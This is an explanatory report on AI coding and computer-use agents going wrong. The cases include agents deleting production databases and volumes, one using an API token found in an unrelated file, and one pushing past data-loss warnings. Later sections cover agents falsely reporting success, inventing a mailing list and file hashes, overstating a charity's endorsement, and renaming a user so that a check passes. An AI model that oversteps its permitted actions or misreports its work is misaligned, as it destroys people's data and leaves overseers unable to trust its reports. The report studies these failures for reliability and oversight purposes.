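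He expected the plan to list five or six new resources, but it listed about a hundred. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it had started applying the plan before he noticed the number. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so many resources. Claude answered that Terraform had no record of any existing ones.

By then Terraform had created some duplicates. Grigorev asked Claude to identify the new resources with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. According to Rootly, he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Claude reported that it had identified the duplicates and started deleting them. Neither account suggests that it got the list wrong.

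Meanwhile Grigorev packed the Terraform folder on his old computer into an archive, including the production state file, and copied it across. He thought the clean-up was finished, and pointed Claude to the archive to compare the new resources with the old ones. Claude unpacked it, and Grigorev didn't notice that the production state file had replaced the one in the working folder.

Claude then wrote that it could not complete the deletion as it had been doing and would run `terraform destroy`. Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This was sensible reasoning about the state file that had been in the folder before Claude unpacked the archive:

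| State file in the working folder | What `terraform apply` would create | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, on the new laptop | About a hundred resources, mostly duplicates | Nothing |
| After the interrupted apply | The rest of the hundred | The new duplicates |
| After Claude unpacked the archive | The few resources for the new site | The production system |

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, which confused the automation about what was safe to delete. That mistake left the state file missing, which led to the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` has nothing to delete when the state file is empty. The deletion happened because the real file came back while Claude was still cleaning up. Gruntwork, a company that makes Terraform tools, distinguishes these two steps in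 its account.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* gives a different account, in which Claude followed the new state file and destroyed everything so that it could set things up properly. That doesn't fit the message Grigorev quotes, in which Claude described the target as the resources it was already trying to remove. The message is also better evidence than a later confession under questioning, because Claude wrote it before the command ran.

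Grigorev's two accounts differ on his own role. In the alexeyondata post, Claude announced the `terraform destroy` command and he didn't stop it, but in the interview, Claude proposed it and he agreed. Either way, he saw the command and thought it was reasonable.

Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline describes the command used here as "auto-approve", which skips the question. He might have objected to the list, which would have included the course database. An hour earlier, he had noticed the first mistake from the length of a list.

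### What AWS could restore

The command removed the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers, which spread traffic between servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a snapshot of it every night at 2 a.m. But the automated snapshots had disappeared along with the database. He could see a record that the latest one had been made, but when he clicked on it, nothing was there.

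Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan with a promised response within an hour, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS replied in about 40 minutes and confirmed that the deletion request had covered the database and all its snapshots. It then found a snapshot that customers cannot see, which took its staff about a day to make available to him. The restored database had 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone.

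Grigorev could not have known that the hidden copy existed. He had already begun planning how to continue the current course without the data. Without the copy, the data from the older courses would have been lost permanently.

### A live database used as scratch space

Five months later, a developer tried Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and within ten minutes it wiped a live database hosted on Supabase. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to 28 July and includes the opening of the developer's Reddit post. The developer wrote that weaker models had worked on the same project and "never wiped my database".

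Most of the technical detail comes from Antipov (2026), *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. The title translates a message from the agent, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the schema (the definition of the tables) by itself. The project used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's tables in line with a description in the code. Prisma changes the tables through migrations, files of commands that take them from one version to the next.

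Versions of Prisma before Prisma 8 need a second, disposable database, called a shadow database, to plan a migration. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma, explains that these versions replay the whole migration history there to work out what the real tables should look like. They wipe the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but hosted services such as Supabase often don't allow that, so the user has to supply a database address.

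The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database set as the shadow database. Prisma emptied it and rebuilt the tables from an outdated folder of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, BlogPost and ApiKey, disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. Their disappearance makes this explanation more credible, since a simple command to delete the data would not have emptied some tables and removed others.

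The agent may have thought the address belonged to a test database, which is how Antipov's headline describes the case. Or it may have known that the database was live but believed that Prisma would only read from it. The command is consistent with both beliefs, and checking the address would have corrected only the first. The agent's reasoning just before the command would probably show which one it held.

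The agent stopped a few minutes later, wrote that it had to check for damage, and then told the developer what it had done. The site was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

### Amazon and Kiro

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an outage at AWS the previous December. Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February. The newspaper's claims appear here as The Decoder reported them:

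| Question | *Financial Times*, citing employees | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What was the cause? | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, "specifically misconfigured access controls" |
| How serious was it? | A customer-facing system was down for 13 hours | A "brief" interruption to one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
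| Was there a second outage? | Yes, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer | "Entirely false" |

The two explanations of the cause are compatible, because misconfigured access would explain how Kiro could delete the environment but not why it decided to. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment. Amazon argues that the same fault could have occurred with any tool or with a person typing commands. That is true of the misconfigured access, but a person with the same access might not have chosen to rebuild a live system from scratch.

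It isn't clear that Kiro held a false belief. It may have mistaken the environment for a disposable one, as the Supabase agent may have, or it may have known that the system was live and misjudged how long the rebuild would take or how much that mattered. The case is weak evidence about agents' beliefs because the newspaper's sources are anonymous, Amazon sells Kiro, and neither side has published a log.

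A second dispute, in March, produced a clearer example. After press reports linked AI to outages in Amazon's online shop, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed wrong advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) treats the two rebuttals as signs that the company is on the defensive. Some suspicion is reasonable. Nolan reports that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the incidents. Still, Amazon described the wiki error specifically and conceded that an AI tool gave bad advice.

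### Whose mistake it was

The command `terraform destroy` takes its target from the state file rather than naming resources itself, just as a database tool may take its target from an address in a settings file. The same command can therefore delete a test system or a company's records. An approval prompt showing only the command would have given Grigorev no new information, because he read the command and shared the agent's mistake. In April 2026 PocketOS also lost data after an agent made an untested assumption about a staging volume, which is storage for a test copy.

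Grigorev says the accident was his fault, not Claude's. This is reasonable, since he had skipped the permission prompts and ignored good advice to keep the projects separate, but it doesn't settle where the false belief came from. He had asked only for a comparison with the archive, which required Claude to read the old state file. Claude instead replaced the current file with it, so the evidence that the target had changed was in Claude's own record of the session. Grigorev never saw the swap. He told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked his production state into the working folder and then run the command, because he knew exactly what it would do. On this evidence the immediate error was mostly Claude's, although Grigorev had created the conditions for it.

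The Supabase agent's mistake is more excusable. In most software, a "diff" command compares two things and changes neither, so a person could easily run this one without expecting damage. Prisma warns users in its documentation not to give the same address for the real database and the shadow, presumably because it thought they might do so. Madden goes further and argues that such losses "aren't really agent failures" but failures of tools. This argument helps him promote Prisma 8, which has no shadow database, but it also means admitting a serious flaw in his company's earlier product. The agent's mistake is still less excusable than a hurried beginner's would be, because the agent chose an option with "shadow" in its name and could have looked up what the option did.

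Madden also mentions a Claude Code session in which a request to change one field ended with the loss of 87 tables. The project's settings file pointed to the production database, so anyone running the command from that folder would have reached it. The agent, however, pushed past a warning about data loss. Madden points out that such warnings often name the option that overrides them, which an agent trying to get a command to finish is likely to use.

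In the Amazon case, the wiki page itself was wrong, and an engineer who read it directly could have drawn the same conclusion. But the engineer might have noticed the page's age, which an AI tool can easily leave out of its answer.

Grigorev has since moved his state file to S3, so every computer he uses has the same record. This would have prevented the duplicates and everything that followed from them. It does not make `terraform destroy` safer, because the working folder is now always connected to the production record. He therefore also turned on deletion protection, gave the new site its own Terraform project, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

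## PocketOS, April 2026: an untested assumption and a written confession

Like Grigorev, PocketOS lost its live database to an agent that apparently thought it was cleaning up a test system. This time nobody saw the command before it ran, and the agent gave its reasons only when the company's founder asked for them afterwards. The press widely quoted this "confession", often as proof of what had gone wrong.

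PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting provider, and used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### One call to Railway

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, a conflict between login details. It decided by itself to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. For that it needed an API token, a string that a program sends to prove it has permission, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.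 The agent then used curl to send Railway this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. The volume held the live data and, by Crane's account, the backups. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups.

Crane doesn't explain why deleting a volume would solve a login problem. One possible reason is that some databases store their password in the volume when they first start and ignore later changes to the password in their settings. Deleting the volume makes the database start afresh with the new password. Developers do this on their own machines, where the data are disposable. If the agent had this in mind, its plan would have suited a staging database with nothing worth keeping.

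The instruction identifies the volume only by a code, which doesn't show whether it belongs to staging or production. The agent may have mistaken the production volume's code for the staging volume's. Or the two environments may have shared a volume, and the agent assumed that deleting it would affect only staging. The agent's later explanation suggests a shared volume, while Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, calls it a production volume. Looking up what the volume was attached to would have revealed either mistake.

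### The date and the recovery

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* give that date, but The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* gives 25 April. Crane's post confirms the earlier date, because he places the deletion on a Friday afternoon and refers to 23 April as the day before. He published the post on 25 April, which probably explains the later date.

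Reports also disagree about how much PocketOS lost, mainly because they appeared at different times. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) described the loss as irretrievable.

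Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) called the recovery apparently complete. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* describes what Railway found as a more recent backup, so any data added between that backup and the deletion could be missing. Nobody has reported such a loss. The three months of bookings were almost certainly recovered, though only PocketOS and Railway can confirm this.

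Abdelwahab explained that the agent's call set off a chain of deletions that made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of hardware failure or a disaster, and he did not make clear which copies the company used to restore the data. AWS had likewise restored Grigorev's data from a snapshot he could not see. Neither customer could have counted on such a recovery. In *Database Recovery*, another Railway user, persone950, asked for help with a production database deleted by mistake, and Railway's support bot replied that the company does not recover data lost to users' own actions.

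Much of the two-day wait seems to have had little to do with the technical work. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. In his post, Crane quotes Cooper's reply that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but also complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, so it is unclear when they were properly in touch.

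### Who blamed whom

Crane blamed both companies, and thought Railway's failures were "arguably worse" because they affected all its customers. He objected that Railway's API deleted a volume without asking for confirmation, that Railway kept backups in the volume they were supposed to protect, and that a token made for managing domains could delete a database. He criticized Cursor for advertising "Destructive Guardrails" that were supposed to stop commands that could damage production systems. He also noted that a Cursor employee had admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves. He left the model's responsibility for a later article.

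Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on X replied that user error could be as much to blame as Cursor or Railway. Crane told one critic that PocketOS had made a mistake by keeping a production key on its computer, but he compared himself to a driver who paid for airbags and found out after a crash that there were none.

Railway accepted part of the criticism. Abdelwahab acknowledged that deletions through the API took effect at once, while users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, and he said the company had since added the delay to the API. But he disputed Crane's claim that customers could not limit a Railway token to one environment, and listed a type that allows this. Crane's token covered his whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process made this the easiest kind to create.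 Crane still had a point, because none of the ordinary tokens on Abdelwahab's list is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. Cooper more bluntly described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" that had received a token with full permissions.

Cursor and Anthropic do not appear to have commented. Leib asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery.

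Abdelwahab also suggested that agents often don't grasp the difference between staging and production, and that this one had decided deletion was a reasonable step. He may be right, but Railway's servers would have received only the agent's request, not its reasoning. Cursor's record of the session would be better evidence, particularly anything the model wrote just before it sent the command. Crane's post includes the command and the confession, but not that record.

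### What the agent confessed to

Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent began its reply by quoting a rule against guessing, in capitals and with an expletive, and admitted breaking it. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had not verified this, checked whether the environments shared the volume, or read Railway's documentation. It added that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, and that it had "violated every principle I was given".

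That last claim goes too far. The one rule about destructive actions that the agent quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, such as a forced overwrite of shared code, unless the user asks for them. The agent argued that deleting a Railway volume was far worse than a forced overwrite. That is a fair reading of the rule's purpose, but the deletion was not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it. Crane confirmed that the rules the agent cited were consistent with Cursor's published instructions and with his own. A more accurate account would have mentioned the gap in those rules.

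Reporters also read more into the confession than it shows. PC Gamer concluded that the AI knew it was going against its guidelines and "pressed ahead anyway", and Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent knew it was in the wrong. But an agent that guesses a deletion will affect only staging has a false belief about the deletion. The confession shows only that the agent could recognize the conflict once Crane asked, not that it was considering the rules when it acted. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* was more careful and warned readers that some details came from the chatbot itself. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argued that a chatbot cannot really confess. Its writer added that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own.

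The confession mixes statements about what happened in the session with statements about why it happened, and the two need different evidence:

| The agent's statement | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Crane had not asked it to delete anything | The conversation |
| It did not read Railway's documentation | The list of tool calls |
| It did not check whether the environments shared the volume | The list of tool calls |
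| It guessed that the deletion would affect staging only | Reasoning written before the call, or a rerun with that belief corrected |
| It deleted the volume to fix the credential mismatch | Reasoning written before the call, or a rerun without the mismatch |

### Why a later explanation may miss the cause

When Crane typed his question, Cursor would have added it to the record of the session and sent the whole text to the model. By then the record included the command, the rules and the news that production data had disappeared. Anyone could have written a similar confession from it. To test whether the agent's confession contained anything more, someone could give the record to a different model and ask why the agent had acted as it did. If the second model gave the same explanation, the agent's confession was probably based only on the record.

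*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives reasons to doubt a model's explanations of its own output. It argues that models lack access to the internal processes that produce their answers, and that they may also give coherent but misleading accounts because of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The agent's confession came in reply to a question from Crane that invited an admission of guilt.

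Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what really caused the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns this into a test. The researchers give a model a prompt and record its decision $Y$. They then insert a piece of text, $\Delta$, and record the new decision $Y'$ and the model's explanation of it. Two values follow:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbf{1}\{Y' \neq Y\}, \qquad \mathcal{M} = \mathbf{1}\{\Delta \text{ is mentioned in the explanation}\}$$

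Influence, $\mathcal{I}$, is 1 if the inserted text changed the decision and 0 if it didn't. Mention, $\mathcal{M}$, is 1 if the explanation cites the inserted text. A faithful explanation mentions the text when it made a difference and leaves it out otherwise, so the correlation between $\mathcal{I}$ and $\mathcal{M}$ over many prompts measures how faithful a model's explanations are. The researchers also train the model by rewarding it when the two values match.

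The same idea would work on the PocketOS session. Someone with the full record could restart the agent just before the deletion, with one added line stating that the volume also serves production. If the agent usually stopped, its belief about staging had mattered, as it claimed in its confession. If it usually deleted the volume anyway, the confession would be wrong about the cause. The test would need several reruns because a model can choose differently each time, and there is no sign that anyone has tried it.

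Even reasoning written before an action may not show why the agent acted. In one example, *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent to begin its reasoning from the premise that humans are not changing the climate. The agent's final answer barely changed, with a similarity score of 0.97 to the original. The paper concluded that the written reasoning was a justification added to an answer the model would have given anyway. It is reassuring that the model did not adopt a false premise, but the example means Cursor's record might not settle why the agent deleted the volume.

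### What a model can learn from its own log

An explanation can still be useful when the model gets it by rereading the log. A log of several hundred tool calls is tedious for a person to read, but a model can quickly find the command that did the damage and the check that should have come first. The user can then verify both.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found evidence that a model's explanations carry some information about how it makes decisions. It had other models predict the model's decisions with and without its explanations. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The results were similar when the predictors saw the model's reasoning instead of the explanation it gave users.

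This gain is a reason not to dismiss such explanations entirely, but even for the best models it leaves about two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. An explanation can improve predictions by showing what a model generally pays attention to, without being right about a particular decision. Crane needed to know about one decision, and a modest average improvement doesn't help much with that.

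### Testing whether models can look inward

The claim that models have no access to their own processing is probably too strong. A model that rereads a session also recomputes much of its earlier internal activity, and its answer can draw on that activity as well as on the text. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could notice a concept planted in its internal activity. The researchers identified a pattern of activity that corresponded to a concept, such as text in capital letters. They added this pattern while the model was running and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said that it did and named the concept. It reported the injection immediately, before the concept had appeared in anything it had written, so it could not have worked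 out the answer by reading its own text. It succeeded only about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

The prompt also gives the model a lot of help. In the version in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researcher tells the model that half the trials will contain an injected thought, then asks whether it detects one. A model that always said yes would be right half the time, so the result depends on the model also naming the right concept and not reporting a thought when none was injected. An agent facing a question like Crane's is not told what the possibilities are.

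Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to asking an agent about a past action. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's earlier reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called it an accident. When they also injected the matching concept into the model's activity at that earlier point, it more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for choosing it. So the model was checking something about its earlier state, but it also made up a motive for a choice it had never made. An agent could do the same when a user asks why it ran a command.

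Anthropic also warns that a model can add invented details to a correct report. Claude Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", which the researchers thought might be an embellishment prompted by the question. Likewise, the agent's statement that it guessed about staging could be accurate even if the self-reproach around it is only stylistic.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to make admissions more reliable by rewarding them. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after its main answer, stating which instructions it should have followed and whether it had. A grader scored the report only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting to cheating did not reduce the model's reward.

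On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit about a fifth of its violations. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, because the model already admitted many of its violations when asked.

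These confessions differ from the one Crane received. The model writes one whether or not anything has gone wrong, and nobody has accused it first, so there is less pressure on it to admit fault. OpenAI could also check the confessions against what it knew its model had done.

The confessions mainly address what the model did, not why. They also depend on the model recognising its mistake. If Crane's agent believed it had deleted a disposable volume, an honest report written straight afterwards might have mentioned an unrequested deletion, but not the loss of production data. The report would also have come too late to stop the command.

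### The explanations from Gemini and Replit

Gemini CLI's explanation that `mkdir` had probably failed was a reasonable guess from the log. But if the harness altered the path, Gemini's record would have contained the command it wrote, not the one Windows received. In that case, neither rereading the record nor perfect introspection would have revealed the fault, because it was outside the model.

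Part of the explanation Replit's agent gave Lemkin can be checked against the log. If the log shows that the agent's queries came back empty, that would be a useful clue to the false belief behind the deletion. The agent also said it "panicked", which is what a person might say in the same position, but the log can't confirm this because it lists only commands and results.

In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke criticised Lemkin for making the agent write a grovelling apology, and argued that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a really bad idea. A practical reason to follow this advice is that the apology stays in the conversation and becomes part of what the model works from next, when the user may need its help to recover the data. Asking for the exact commands and their output, in order, gives the user something to check. In the Antigravity case of July 2026, the most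 informative part of the agent's account was a deletion command ending in a single backslash.

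## Computer-use agents: judging progress from the screen

The coding agents that deleted data at PocketOS and elsewhere received text in response to their actions, such as an exit code, an error message or a list of files. An agent that operates a screen usually has to tell from a screenshot whether a click did anything, and software often looks the same whether or not an action succeeded.

### What a click returns

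According to Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool*, the harness needs to return an image only when Claude requests a screenshot or a close-up. For typing or a click at given coordinates, a short text such as "OK" is enough.

This "OK" means that the harness pressed the mouse button, but it doesn't show what was under the pointer. Suppose an agent has to put an email address in a web form and submit it:

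| Action | What comes back | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Click the email box | "OK" | The click landed beside the box |
| Type the address | "OK" | The text went into another box, or nowhere |
| Click "Submit" | "OK" | The site rejected the form or never received it |
| Take a screenshot | An image | The page is still loading, or an error message is further down |

An exit code at least comes from the program that did the work, whereas the "OK" after a click comes from the harness, which has no information about what the button was for. The harness can report an error if an action fails to run, for example because the coordinates are outside the screen, but a click on an empty part of the page runs without error.

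Claude can also request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. When it does, it decides what to type before seeing where the click landed. The harness should skip the remaining actions if one fails to run, but a click that misses its target doesn't count as a failure.

Anthropic warns that Claude "sometimes assumes outcomes of its actions without explicitly checking their results". It advises developers to tell the model to take a screenshot after each step and move on only after confirming that the outcome is right. It also suggests ending each group of actions with a screenshot and pausing briefly after clicks in slow applications. Even so, it tells developers not to use Claude without human oversight for tasks that need perfect precision.

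Agents take frequent screenshots, and each one uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens of the context window, so harnesses often discard old ones. For some models, Anthropic suggests keeping only the last three. If an agent wrongly writes "form submitted" because it didn't look closely at a screenshot, the harness may soon discard the image the agent could have used to correct the mistake.

### When the screen misleads

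A screenshot can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested this with a notification that disappeared after 4 seconds and an agent that took 5.3 seconds to respond. The agent succeeded in every trial when the screen stayed unchanged until it responded, and also when the notification disappeared but the software still accepted clicks that would have been valid at the start. It failed every live trial, although it had identified the right target. An agent in this position may conclude that it chose the wrong button when it was only too slow.

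A harness can help by comparing the page before and after each action and reporting to the model whether anything changed, but the comparison can be wrong. An early version of the harness in *WebFovea* (2026) checked only the main part of a web page. When the agent clicked successfully inside an embedded frame (a separate page shown within the first), the harness reported "no detectable change" and the model abandoned an action that had worked. Fixing the feedback alone did not change the model's behaviour, so the harness also enforced limits on the agent's actions.

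Models can also miss obvious evidence. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs of a small web agent and found that in 29 of them the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page did not change.

Some correct clicks have no immediate visible effect. If an agent picks a colour in a drawing program, the canvas looks the same until it draws something. A prompt in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) allows the agent to assume success in such cases, while one in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) forbids this without clear evidence in the screenshots. Assuming success is reasonable when choosing a colour, because the next brushstroke will reveal a mistake, but not when submitting a payment, because the agent may have no reason to look again.

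The hardest case is a page that shows a success message when nothing has happened. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built copies of seven kinds of website and ran 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once with a fault such as a slow response, a click that did not register, or a false "Saved" message. A program then checked the site's stored data, regardless of what the agent had reported.

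In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the return, received a forged success response, and declared the run finished at the fifth step without checking the order's status. It had passed the same task on the normal site. Six agents that read web pages as text failed 70% of their 504 runs with forged success responses. To pass, they had to reread the relevant page and notice that nothing had changed.

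### How often agents wrongly declare success

Yin and colleagues tested three models both with the text of each page and with screenshots only. These are the results on the sites with faults:

| Model | Input | Tasks passed | Runs declared finished that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Screenshots | 13.1% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text | 35.1% | 65% |
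| GPT-5.4 | Screenshots | 5.6% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Text | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Screenshots | 15.8% | 65% |

The agents with screenshots did much worse, but often because they struggled to operate the site rather than because they held a false belief. They declared only 38–51% of their runs finished. Most of their classified failures ended without the agent declaring the run finished, typically after it had repeated one action many times. The text-based agents could usually operate the site, but in 75% of their classified failures they declared the run finished while a required change was missing.

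People who attempted 140 of the tasks passed 66.4% of them on the first try when the sites had faults, compared with 76.4% on the normal sites. They saw only the ordinary page, so the page usually contained enough evidence to complete the task. The faults lowered the text-based agents' pass rates by 18 to 28 percentage points. Yin and colleagues chose the faults to cause trouble, so the agents' error rates are probably much higher than on ordinary websites.

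Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, measured false claims of success without adding faults. They ran an agent based on the model Qwen3.7-Plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a set of short jobs in ordinary desktop programs. It failed 71 and claimed success in 64 of those. Of the other seven failures, six reached the step limit and a content filter stopped one. The agent could declare failure but never did in about 9,100 calls to the model.

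So this agent claimed success in 90% of its failures, but only 19% of its success claims were false, because it usually succeeded. The second figure depends on how hard the tasks are. Let $f$ be the share of tasks the agent fails, $c$ the chance that it claims success after failing, and $s$ the chance that it claims success after succeeding. The share of its claims that are false is

$$\frac{fc}{fc+(1-f)s}$$

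Here $f$ is 0.20, $c$ is 0.90 and $s$ is 0.92. If the same agent failed 80% of its tasks and nothing else changed, about 80% of its success claims would be false. Differences in failure rate therefore account for much of the gap between 19% and the rates in the table. Even if an agent's reporting habits stay the same, a user can't assume that its success claims are as reliable on difficult jobs as on easy ones.

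The agent sometimes noticed the problem before it claimed success. In one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then reported the task done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, but a simple misreading of the screen does not easily explain such a run.

Agents that don't use a screen also falsely claim success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, among agents designed to signal when they have finished, such claims made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated personal apps. The tasks are too different to compare this figure directly with the 90%, but reading the screen more accurately is unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

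### The contact list that never existed

Short tests end soon after an agent makes a claim about its progress, but AI Village, a project run by the research initiative AI Digest, shows what can happen when agents keep working for weeks. Each model has its own computer, internet access and a memory it writes itself, and all the models share a group chat. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the project started with four agents running two hours a day and now has 27 running eight hours a day.

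In spring 2025 the agents decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how OpenAI's o3 took charge of finding a venue and began by inventing a budget. Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with a venue by email before finding out that it cost $7,500, which the agents didn't have. o3 also insisted that it had a phone and could call venues.

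It then invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet thought it was being told to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the contacts. AI Digest records in its timeline that o3 also reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. A hash is a code calculated from a file's contents, so o3 had made these up.

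The agents could not easily disprove the list's existence by looking for it, because a failed search, like the empty query results at Replit, could also mean that they had looked in the wrong place. The empty file probably made things worse, since a file with the right name and no contents looks like an export that went wrong. The agents seem to have thought the contacts were lost, judging by a message in which one person told them categorically that no sign-up responses had gone missing. The message said that one agent had probably hallucinated the list and the others had saved it to their memories.

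Several people told the agents this, but the agents kept searching. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to "rebuild" the list from its mailbox and produced one containing the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet added three venues to its own version, and o3 later added some media outlets. These lists were real files, so any agent that later found one would have had better evidence that the original list existed than there was when o3 invented it.

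The agents finally accepted that the list had never existed. On 18 June, 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park. In *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, Carrigan quotes the project team as saying that the false belief spread to every agent through "sycophantic agreement" and wasted more than eight hours. The agents ran for two hours a day, so eight hours was four days of running time, unless the team added up the time of several agents.

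Agents made similar errors on later goals. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. One charity, Heifer International, declined to use a tool that the agents had built to check whether people qualified for benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the charity had "validated" it, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying" it worldwide. More accurate observation would not have helped, because Opus 4.1 had read the rejection correctly and had it in memory alongside Sonnet's claim.

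Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to make the opposite mistake. It missed buttons, blamed faults in the software and gave up. It was doing well in one game but quit because the screen wouldn't scroll, although there was nothing to scroll to. These errors waste less of other people's time than an invented endorsement, but they also give the user a false account of why the work stopped.

AI Village had not found a case in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied. The project's staff can inspect the agents' memories and reasoning, so their account of events is more reliable than one that depends on an agent's later explanation. But the Village is not a controlled experiment, and the staff chose the most striking episodes to write about.

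### From a simulated company to OSWorld 2.0

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, December 2024) introduced 175 office tasks in a simulated software company with its own websites and chat program. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to question, so it renamed another user to match. A check that looked only for the name on the screen would have passed, even though the agent was no closer to reaching the right person.

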